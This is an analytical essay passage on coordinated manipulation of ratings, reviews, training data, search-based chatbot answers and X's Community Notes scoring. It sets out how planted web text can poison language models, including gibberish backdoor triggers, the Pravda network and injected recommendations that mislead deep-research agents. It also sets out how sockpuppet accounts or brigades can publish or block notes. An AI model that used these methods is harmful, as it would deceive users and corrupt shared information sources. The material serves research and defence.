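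The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, respected Elizabeth Gilbert's decision to halt her book's release but told NPR that it would not support a publisher pressuring an author to withdraw a book, according to Michigan Public's *Elizabeth Gilbert halts release of a new book after outcry* (2023). The head of PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, called the decision "regrettable" (Fortune, 2023). In October 2023, Goodreads said that it could now temporarily stop ratings of a book during unusual activity and that it was removing ratings from such periods. It still let people rate books before publication, according to Publishers Weekly. Closing ratings until advance copies exist would have prevented this case with almost no loss to readers.

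A more recent surge followed OpenAI's announcement on 28 February 2026 of a deal with the US Department of War, which its competitor Anthropic had declined to work with. One-star reviews of ChatGPT on Apple's App Store rose by 775% that Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and passed 5,000 on Monday, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Those percentages imply that the app had been getting only about 50 one-star reviews a day.

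*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a boycott, but neither article shows that anyone organised the reviews. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled on the Saturday, which suggests that many people were angry enough to stop using the app. The surge in ratings may therefore not have needed an organiser.

### When an AI model summarises the reviews

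Many people will never read the reviews if a language model has already summarized them. Heise's *App Store* describes how Apple's App Store produces such summaries. A filter first removes spam, insults and fraudulent reviews. One model then extracts the main points from each remaining review, and another sorts the points into topics. The system summarizes the most relevant topics in 100 to 300 characters. Apple says the summaries were faithful to the reviews in its own evaluations.

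Unlike an average rating, a summary of reviews leaves out ratings without text, which would have excluded more than two thirds of the people who rated *The Snow Forest*. A campaign's written reviews affect the summary more if they all make the same point.

A short summary of reviews can change suddenly when a topic becomes common enough to be included, whereas an average rating falls a little with each one-star review. If a restaurant has 400 ordinary reviews and 100 hostile ones that all mention the war, perhaps 90 of the ordinary reviews mainly discuss the service, 80 the dumplings, 70 the prices, and the rest a dozen other topics. A system that chooses topics by how often they come up would put the war first, although four fifths of the reviewers never mentioned it. With 60 hostile reviews, the war might not appear in a two-sentence summary at all.

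The system might instead discard the war reviews as irrelevant. Heise mentions resentment towards an app's developer among the things that can distort Apple's summaries. Without the war reviews, the summary describes the food better, but if their stars still count, visitors will see praise for the dumplings next to an unexplained rating of 3.8.

No one seems to have published a test of how adding a coordinated flood of reviews changes the summary. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary disagreement. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several models summarised 300 opinions on each of a range of topics. All the models represented minority opinions less well than the others, and the gap was about 34 times as large as when the researchers picked opinions at random. *Less Is More?* (2025) warns that summaries of product reviews can give too much space to either the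 positive or the negative ones.

If the first result carries over to reviews, a small campaign would have less than proportional influence on the summary, and one that wrote most of the reviews would have more. During a crisis, a campaign could reach that majority within hours on a page with few reviews, and the model would then leave out ordinary customers' opinions.

Platforms have to decide which reviews count before they sample them for a summary. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) recommends giving the model a small set of reviews that reflects the full range of opinion, because models otherwise overweight the majority view. This would not help much against a review campaign, because if a fifth of the reviews come from the campaign, about a fifth of a representative sample will too.

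Researchers could test this directly at little cost by adding 20, 50 or 100 campaign reviews, in varied or identical wording, to 400 real ones and recording when the war first appears in the summary. They could also check what happens after the platform removes the campaign reviews, since a summary written during the surge will still contain the campaign's message until the platform has the model write a new one.

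### Protest under censorship

The case for the 2022 reviews is strongest in Russia itself. The authorities blocked Twitter on 26 February and Facebook and the BBC on 4 March, and they banned the media from using words such as "war" and "invasion". Google Maps and Tripadvisor stayed open, presumably because nobody thought of them as news sites. Some of the messages were practical. One told relatives where to find lists of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, and another, which one user posted in eight Tripadvisor threads, explained how to reach the BBC from Russia.

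The reviewers were not necessarily deceiving anyone, either. One template that Quartz translated began, "Good afternoon. I have never been to your restaurant. Unfortunately, I never will." This is plainly not a judgment of the food. It clearly violates any rule that requires first-hand experience, yet a protester who invents a bad meal has a fair chance of getting through. *Picketing the Virtual Storefront*, a study of two political disputes on Yelp in 2018, likewise found that people could game the site's criteria and that moderation excluded some sincere views.

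Wirzburger (2026), in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent*, argues that buying things is itself political. Some customers care as much about how a company treats its workers as about how its shoes fit, and he thinks platforms should not decide which of these belongs in a review. He objects to vague labels such as "off-topic" and "inauthentic", which let platforms delete both protest and abuse. In 2021, for example, Google removed about 100,000 reviews of the trading app Robinhood from people protesting against its limits on share trading.

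This argument works well for Robinhood and Facebook, where protesters were objecting to something the company had done, but badly for a privately owned café in Ryazan, whose owner hadn't started the war, couldn't stop it and might well have opposed it. Some of the messages were also hateful, including the one about Mariupol, which called Russians murderers and told people not to buy their food. People choosing a restaurant learn nothing about it from a one-star review written in Toronto. As the Belgorod rumour showed, a channel that gets past the censors is equally open to people spreading false alarms.

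Most of the harm to businesses comes from the star ratings, and most of the value to readers comes from the text, so a platform could keep the text and leave the stars out of the average. Steam, an online games shop, similarly marks periods of "off-topic" reviews and hides them by default, but users can change the setting to see everything. Wirzburger complains that this still weakens the protest. I think that is acceptable for a dispute about a video game. In Moscow in 2022, though, the activists were trying to reach people who weren't looking for news about the war, and those people would have had no reason to change the setting.

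## How planted text and votes enter training data and search answers

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web to answer a user's question and the model reads the results. Training changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters, while retrieval does not. Deleting planted text after training therefore doesn't undo its effect, and the same is true of false ratings.

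To influence training, a campaign has to place text on pages that a crawler (software that copies web pages in bulk) will visit, and the text has to get past the developer's filters. The campaign also needs enough text to compete with the other training text on the subject. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, may weaken the effect. This process usually takes months, which is too slow for the first weeks of a war. But the effect can last for as long as people use the model, and the developer may train the next model on the same text.

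Retrieval is much faster, because a page only has to appear in the search results and contain something the model will use. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. By 2 November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. The effect can end just as quickly if the website deletes the page or the search engine stops returning it.

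Outsiders often can't tell which route produced an answer. If the answer links to a page, the chatbot probably retrieved that page. Without a link, the claim may come from training data, from a page the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite, or from a hallucination.

### Reddit votes as a filter

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To select for quality, it kept only pages whose links had at least three karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. The resulting dataset, WebText, held text from about eight million pages. A Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so upvotes from two friends were enough for a page to qualify if nobody voted against it.

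OpenAI used an expanded version of WebText to train GPT-3 in 2020. It made up only about 4% of the text available for training, but OpenAI sampled it so heavily that it supplied 22% of the text used in training. The company also trained a filter to pick other web pages that resembled WebText and a few other trusted collections, so Reddit votes could influence the selection of pages that nobody on Reddit had linked to.

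The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 2022, contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments replying to the same post, and treats the comment with the higher vote score as the preferred one. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is the newer of the two, since an older comment may have more votes just because more people have seen it. This rule makes sense for ordinary voting, but it doesn't help against a campaign, which can vote for a late comment as easily as for an early one. A reward model trained on the pair would then learn that people preferred the campaign's comment.

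Both datasets are now outdated, and open datasets are mostly built by using automated filters to select pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Votes still have a small indirect role, because DCLM's developers trained their quality filter partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A campaign that voted there could at most slightly change the filter's standard for good writing.

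Companies disclose much less about their leading commercial models. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements in 2024 for access to Reddit's data, but neither has said publicly whether votes help decide which posts it trains on. It would be a little surprising if they ignored such an easily available sign of quality.

### How much planted text survives

Most text that people post online never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments under web pages are to reach one. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment software on 3.4% of them. Without posting anything to a live website, they replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words, then ran the copies through the same steps that produced Dolma 3.

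The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 5.5% of those then got past filters for length, repetition, language and quality. For a randomly chosen page, the chance that a planted comment reaches the dataset is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this share of Common Crawl is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But that comparison imagines a campaign that tries to comment on the entire archive.

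The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a short comment is usually kept or dropped along with the article above it. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%. The simulation left out moderators and spam checks, which would lower a comment's chances on a real site. It also tested a pipeline that keeps only English text, so the figures may not apply to comments in Russian, Ukrainian or Arabic.

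### Gibberish triggers and changed beliefs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault, almost regardless of the model's size. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with random text. The trained models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents were a far smaller share of its data, yet about the same number produced the fault.

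At the survival rate above, a group would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into a dataset. About 6,300 of those pages would have comment sections. A well-organised group could do this with automated accounts.

Planting 250 documents can make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but the same number may not change what it writes about Crimea. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so the planted documents are nearly the only evidence of what comes after it, however large the training data is. Crimea appears in an enormous number of documents, and 250 more would have to compete with all of them. A planted opinion would also have to show up when ordinary people ask about the subject in their own words, while the gibberish only has to follow one phrase that they would never type. Developers also train models on how to answer political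 questions, which could undo a planted opinion, but that training is unlikely to include the trigger phrase by chance.

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then compared the probability each model gave a favourable sentence with one name or the other in it. The planted text clearly shifted the models towards the chosen side. After further training as assistants, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15%.

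The amounts of planted text were also much larger than in the gibberish experiment. At the lowest dose, planted text made up one in every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For the largest model, that was roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival test. Even this model was tiny compared with a current chatbot, so the result is only weak evidence about how much text a real campaign would need.

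Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs. A false statement in fluent prose looks like any other statement, so it is easier to get into the data than gibberish, even if it has less effect there.

Governments can supply far more text than any group of commenters. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, concluded from six studies that government control of the media already affects models' answers through training data. In one study, they trained an open model further on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. In two audits, they also found that commercial chatbots answered such questions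 more positively in Chinese than in English. The training experiment is more convincing evidence, because a difference between languages could have several causes.

This influence is probably strongest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, a language of western China. In such a language, an official newspaper may become a large part of what a model learns without any deception or coordinated accounts.

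### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network began in April 2022, and the French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Viginum traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had about 150 domains and published in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year.

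Few people read the network's sites. One of the main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was probably writing for AI models instead, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). NewsGuard said it had confirmed this purpose. It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

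Dougan's speech shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators shared it. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably wasn't created to influence chatbots, though that may have become a purpose later. Low readership could also mean that the operators are bad at finding readers or that somebody pays them by the article. Meta, which has been taking steps to keep the network's domains out of training and retrieval, says that researchers "have hypothesized" that the network aims to influence chatbots. Meta's reason for blocking the domains doesn't depend on whether this is true, since a developer could train on the articles by accident whatever their purpose.

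NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it also urged caution.

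Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's articles, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim therefore had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links, but other websites also carried the claims. Headlines based on the 151 answers said that Russian propaganda had "infected" a third of chatbot answers. The chatbots cited only 92 different articles from the network, although NewsGuard wrote that all 3.6 million were now "incorporated in the outputs" of AI systems.

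*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reached a very different result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked each of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) 13 questions, repeating every question eight times, half from Manchester and half from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Only four answers (1%) used such a link to support a false claim.

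Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which treats a ban that never happened as fact, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to the network. The two groups worded one question identically, asking whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. In NewsGuard's test, four of ten chatbots repeated the claim and cited the network. In the later test, six of 32 answers cited the network, all from Grok. Companies may also have fixed some of the problems in the weeks between the tests, since NewsGuard's audit had received a lot of attention.

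Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, supports this explanation. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no links. All 34 answers with links came from five narrow questions, including two about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. For three of the five, Copilot linked to the network in all eight attempts. The study's 416 answers therefore amount to far fewer independent observations, but the difference between broad and narrow questions is clear.

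The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of reliable pages explains why a search returns a Pravda article, but not why the article was published. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while the Pravda network republishes everything. Yet a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

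Neither test could show whether the network had affected training. In the Harvard study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never linked to the network. Those answers may have come from training data, from uncited pages or from the model's tendency to make things up.

### What newer tests found

NewsGuard's follow-up, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), reported that chatbots failed to refute the network's claims 24% of the time, down from 52% in March. Both figures include answers that neither repeated nor refuted a claim. The improvement is large if the claims were about equally hard in both months.

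Chatbots became worse on false news in general. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that a later NewsGuard audit found a rate of 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the rise to live search, which led chatbots to answer some questions they used to decline, using whatever the search returned. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January rate at more than 28%.

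Three tests from the second half of 2026 looked at Russian sources more broadly. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026).

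| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Mostly the same kind of claims, asked neutrally | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
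| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | An election in Latvia | 18,263 | Cited hostile-state sources: 35% in Russian, 10% in English, 4% in Latvian |

GDI's figure is so high partly because GDI chose subjects where the chatbots were likely to fail and counted answers that attributed or even disputed the claim they repeated. Claude presented a claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence for it.

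The Latvian study, the largest, doesn't fit either side of the Pravda dispute very well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, which appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where a data void can't explain the citations. The language of the question mattered far more. Russian-language questions about Sweden's 2026 election also produced a high citation rate, 21%. The answers were generally factual, so a citation doesn't mean that the chatbot repeated a falsehood, but the chatbots rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

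Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found no increase in these citations as the election approached. They attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. A voter in Riga will get more Kremlin-linked sources by asking in Russian than in Latvian, even if nobody has planted anything.

These results make it doubtful that blocking the Pravda domains achieves much by itself. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers exclude the network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data and filter Russian-language text by topic. But the network copies its articles from elsewhere, so the same claims remain available on other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the results that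 supported such a narrative, because many were on mainstream sites. In GDI's trial with Claude, a list of 191 sites almost eliminated those sites from the search results, but Claude still agreed with the claims roughly as often as before. The trial compared only 34 pairs of answers, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Pages that anyone can edit

A campaign can add text to pages that chatbots already use instead of building its own websites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using agents that run many searches and write a report with sources. They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, most often Reddit. The agents kept returning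 to the same few pages when the researchers varied the question.

The researchers then put software between the agents and the search engine. When a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words to the search engine's short extract from that page, recommending something that didn't exist, such as an invented restaurant. The real page stayed unchanged. The chosen page appeared in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the final report recommended the invented item 38% to 51% of the time, which is 22% to 37% of all runs.

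When the agents read whole Reddit threads, a longer recommendation at the end of a thread still got into 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved the thread, even though it made up less than 4% of the text they had read. Agents often cut long pages short, so they may miss comments at the bottom. Votes that move a comment up would probably give it more influence, so manipulated votes can affect a chatbot's answers even if it never reads the scores.

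The invented items created their own data void, because no other page could contradict a recommendation for a restaurant that doesn't exist. Many reliable reports would contradict a false claim about a famous battle. Even in this experiment, success varied by subject. Agents that had seen the text recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The study didn't include wars or politics, and all three agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

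Commercial agents may be less exposed, but their exposure varies widely. User-posted pages supplied 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either agent because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. After they released a draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such manipulation there. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

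Excluding user-posted pages would stop this kind of manipulation. Doing so lowered the average quality score of one agent's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that the score captures what first-hand accounts add. The loss could be greater in a war, because residents may use Reddit or Telegram to describe an attack hours before a reporter arrives.

Wikipedia is also open to anyone, but other editors can correct or delete what a campaign adds. This safeguard works well on popular articles but badly on those that few people watch. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022.

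Groups have manipulated Wikipedia too. In 2009 the English edition's Arbitration Committee, a volunteer panel that settles disputes, sanctioned editors who had used a private mailing list to coordinate their work on articles about Eastern Europe. They were real people with sincere views, but the list let them support one another in disputes while appearing independent.

The most serious well-documented case is Croatian Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, concluded in an assessment published in 2021 that a group of administrators had controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020. They slanted articles towards the views of the Croatian radical right, particularly on the Second World War, and used their powers against editors who objected. Volunteers have since been able to rewrite the articles, so a chatbot that searches Wikipedia today will find the new versions,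 but a model trained on a copy from 2019 would have learned from the old ones.

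## How Community Notes scores ratings from opposing camps

X designed Community Notes, its fact-checking system, to resist the kind of takeover that happened at Croatian Wikipedia, where the administrators in control needed only one another's agreement. A correction appears in public only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

Contributors propose notes, usually a sentence or two with links to sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Only contributors can see a note until it earns Helpful status (Mohammadi et al., 2026). X started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions, but most research concerns X because it publishes the ratings and the code.

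This is an example of bridging-based rating, which favours items rated well by people who usually disagree. Most of the signals described so far have more effect when more people send them, but in a bridging system the effect also depends on who else agrees.

### The scoring model

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm. The study was a collaboration between Stanford University and X's own Community Notes team. The software counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

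predicted rating = general constant + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The general constant reflects how favourable ratings are overall. The rater term is higher for people who rate every note generously. The rater and the note each have a factor representing viewpoint, and when the two factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note term represents the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. A note needs a note term above 0.40 to appear publicly.

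The software learns the factors from past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Two people who tend to like the same notes therefore end up with similar factors. Which camp gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

Selvam and colleagues compare scoring a note to drawing a line through points on a chart. Each point is a rating, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height in the middle, where the rater factor is zero, gives the note term. If all the high ratings are on the right, a steep line can pass through them and still be low in the middle, but if high ratings are on both sides, only a flat, high line fits.

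The software also favours a steep line, attributing approval to a shared viewpoint as far as the ratings allow. This is because it fits numbers that predict the ratings well but penalises large ones, and the penalty is lighter for the note factor than for the note term. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.03 and 0.15 respectively.

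### A hundred ratings against ten

Suppose the general constant is 0.17, close to its real value, and every rater term is zero. One camp's raters have a factor of 0.5 and the other's have −0.5. To score one note, the software then minimises

(sum of squared errors) + 69 × [0.15 × (note term)² + 0.03 × (note factor)²]

The 69 is the average number of ratings per note in X's data from January 2025, since X scales the penalties by that average.

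If 100 people from the first camp rate a note as helpful, the best fit has a note term of 0.35 and a note factor of 0.88. The predicted rating for these people is

0.17 + 0.35 + (0.5 × 0.88) = 0.96

The predicted rating is close to the 1 that the raters gave, but nearly half of it comes from their shared viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. More ratings from the same camp would barely raise the note term. Even a million would leave it at about 0.37.

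Now suppose only ten people rate the note as helpful, five from each camp. A nonzero slope would fit one camp better and the other worse, so the note factor is zero. The note term is 0.41, and the note passes with a tenth of the ratings. In practice, a note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful.

The core threshold would not stop every one-sided group. If the 100 raters had a factor of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the note term would be 0.44, high enough to pass. The version of the code that Truong and colleagues tested also required a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which this note would fail with a factor of 0.87. X now also requires at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero.

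Selvam and colleagues argue that this design gives the system some inherent resistance to manipulation. A group can win an ordinary vote by adding accounts, but here it also has to look like two groups that disagree, which requires some knowledge of how people on the platform rate notes. The example supports this argument for the simplest kind of brigading, in which one camp arrives in large numbers to promote its own note, but other attacks can get around the design.

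### Accounts with a misleading history

An account's factor depends entirely on its past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can give each a different rating history. When those accounts later agree about a note, the software counts this as agreement between opposing camps.

Selvam and colleagues tested this in a copy of the system. They gave 100 simulated accounts 100 ratings each, chosen to spread the accounts across the range of viewpoints. The accounts' factors ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real contributors. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings from such accounts would lift recent notes over the threshold.

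Fewer than ten ratings were enough to publish up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, assuming that accounts could have factors anywhere between −1 and 1. With the factors that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. The attack works much better for mediocre notes than for notes that most raters consider bad. Among all notes below the 0.40 threshold, 27.2% could be published with fewer than ten ratings, but no note with a score below −0.05 could.

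The researchers estimate that lifting one note costs $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, because X requires each contributor to verify a phone number. The estimate leaves out X's other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks become more useful when an attacker reuses accounts.

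X has also added a defence based on this research. It invites some contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't become Helpful. An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which accounts X invites. Selvam and colleagues estimate that inviting a random 1% of raters would make the attack about a hundred times as expensive, at about $3,000 per note. That might be too expensive for a hobbyist but not for a government.

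The calculation did not account for the fact that a falsely approved note may not last, because publication brings in new raters who can vote it down. But in an emergency, even a few hours under a popular post could be worth the money.

### Blocking a note

If publication requires approval from both camps, either camp can try to prevent it. In the example above, the note with ten helpful ratings had a note term of 0.41. One unhelpful rating from either camp would lower it to 0.38, and three from the same camp would lower it to 0.34. A note with more support is harder to block. Forty helpful ratings, split evenly between the camps, would give a note term of 0.66, and 20 unhelpful ratings from one camp would lower it only to 0.48. The model attributes some of that camp's opposition to viewpoint, so bridging offers some protection here too, but a new note has only a small margin above the publication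 threshold.

People have organised this kind of attack. Columbia Journalism Review described a note correcting a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The poster, known as Shadow of Ezra, then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, it lost its Helpful status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because other people would also have seen and rated the note once it was public.

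Truong and colleagues simulated such campaigns by running X's public code on invented ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked good notes as unhelpful whenever the notes leaned towards the opposing side. When these raters made up about 5% of the total, the software began to block targeted notes more often than others. At about 20%, it blocked every targeted note that deserved publication and left the rest unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could block nine in ten targeted notes.

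The software has a filter that excludes people whose ratings often disagree with the final outcomes. This worked while dishonest raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, they no longer disagreed often enough to be excluded.

A fifth of all raters on X would have been more than 220,000 in mid-2025, when its public data included more than 1.1 million raters. But the simulation distributed ratings across notes largely at random, while a Telegram appeal can send everyone to one note. The overall percentages therefore don't show how many people it takes to block a single correction.

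Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, came closer to a real campaign by adding attacks to 45 million genuine ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 like-minded raters and had each group rate a set of well-regarded notes from the other side as unhelpful. Every target already had at least 200 ratings, but the attacks still moved its score, typically by a little over half a standard deviation with groups of 80. The study didn't report how many notes would have lost their Helpful status.

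Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a weight, which is higher if that person's past ratings closely followed the quality of notes. The current model gives everyone equal influence on the note term after allowing for viewpoint and generosity, whereas their version multiplies the note term by the rater's weight. This reduced the damage by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. They measured damage by squaring each shift, so the 39% reduction means the typical shift was only about 22% smaller.

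The designers' argument that the scoring resists manipulation is therefore much stronger for publishing a note than for blocking one. A single camp can't easily get its own note published, but it has a good chance of blocking a correction, which may be all it wants during a war.

### A dividing line learned before the war

X represents each person's viewpoint with a single number. Selvam and colleagues say this works because the number captures the main disagreement among raters, which is usually political orientation. With more numbers, the software might also sort raters by their taste in tone or humour and require a note to bridge those camps. Goyal and colleagues add that one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that most contributors rate too few notes for the software to estimate several numbers reliably.

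A new war can divide people along different lines from domestic politics. Suppose the ten people in the earlier example disagree about American politics but all support the same side in a foreign conflict. If they approved a note favouring that side, the software would treat their approval as agreement between opponents, and the note would pass. Two people with similar domestic politics might also support opposite sides in the war. If they both approved a note, their agreement would be good evidence that it was fair, but the software would give it less weight because it would place them in the same camp.

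New raters are also a problem because the penalties keep their factors near zero until there are enough ratings to estimate them, so the software initially treats these raters as neutral. Goyal and colleagues point out that approval from apparently neutral raters affects the note term most. If a war prompts thousands of its supporters to start rating, some may count as neutral when their opinions are strongest. Requiring helpful ratings from both sides of zero limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

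Truong and colleagues assumed in their simulations that a single number correctly describes each person's viewpoint. Their results therefore show how the model performs when its main assumption is true, and it could make more mistakes in a conflict that cuts across the usual camps. Researchers could test this directly with X's public data by fitting the model only to notes about a particular war and checking whether raters fall into the same two groups as they do on other subjects.

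### Delay and coverage in a crisis

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined a sample of widely shared false claims about the 2024 US hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% received a visible note, and the notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). More generally, ISD found a median delay of over 15 hours between a misleading post and a Helpful note, while posts get most of their views in the first few hours.

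Other measurements also suggest that notes are often late or absent. According to Truong and colleagues, X published 8.3% of all notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. The share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. These figures are based on proposed notes and the hurricane figure is based on false claims, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse the problem is during a crisis than in an ordinary week.

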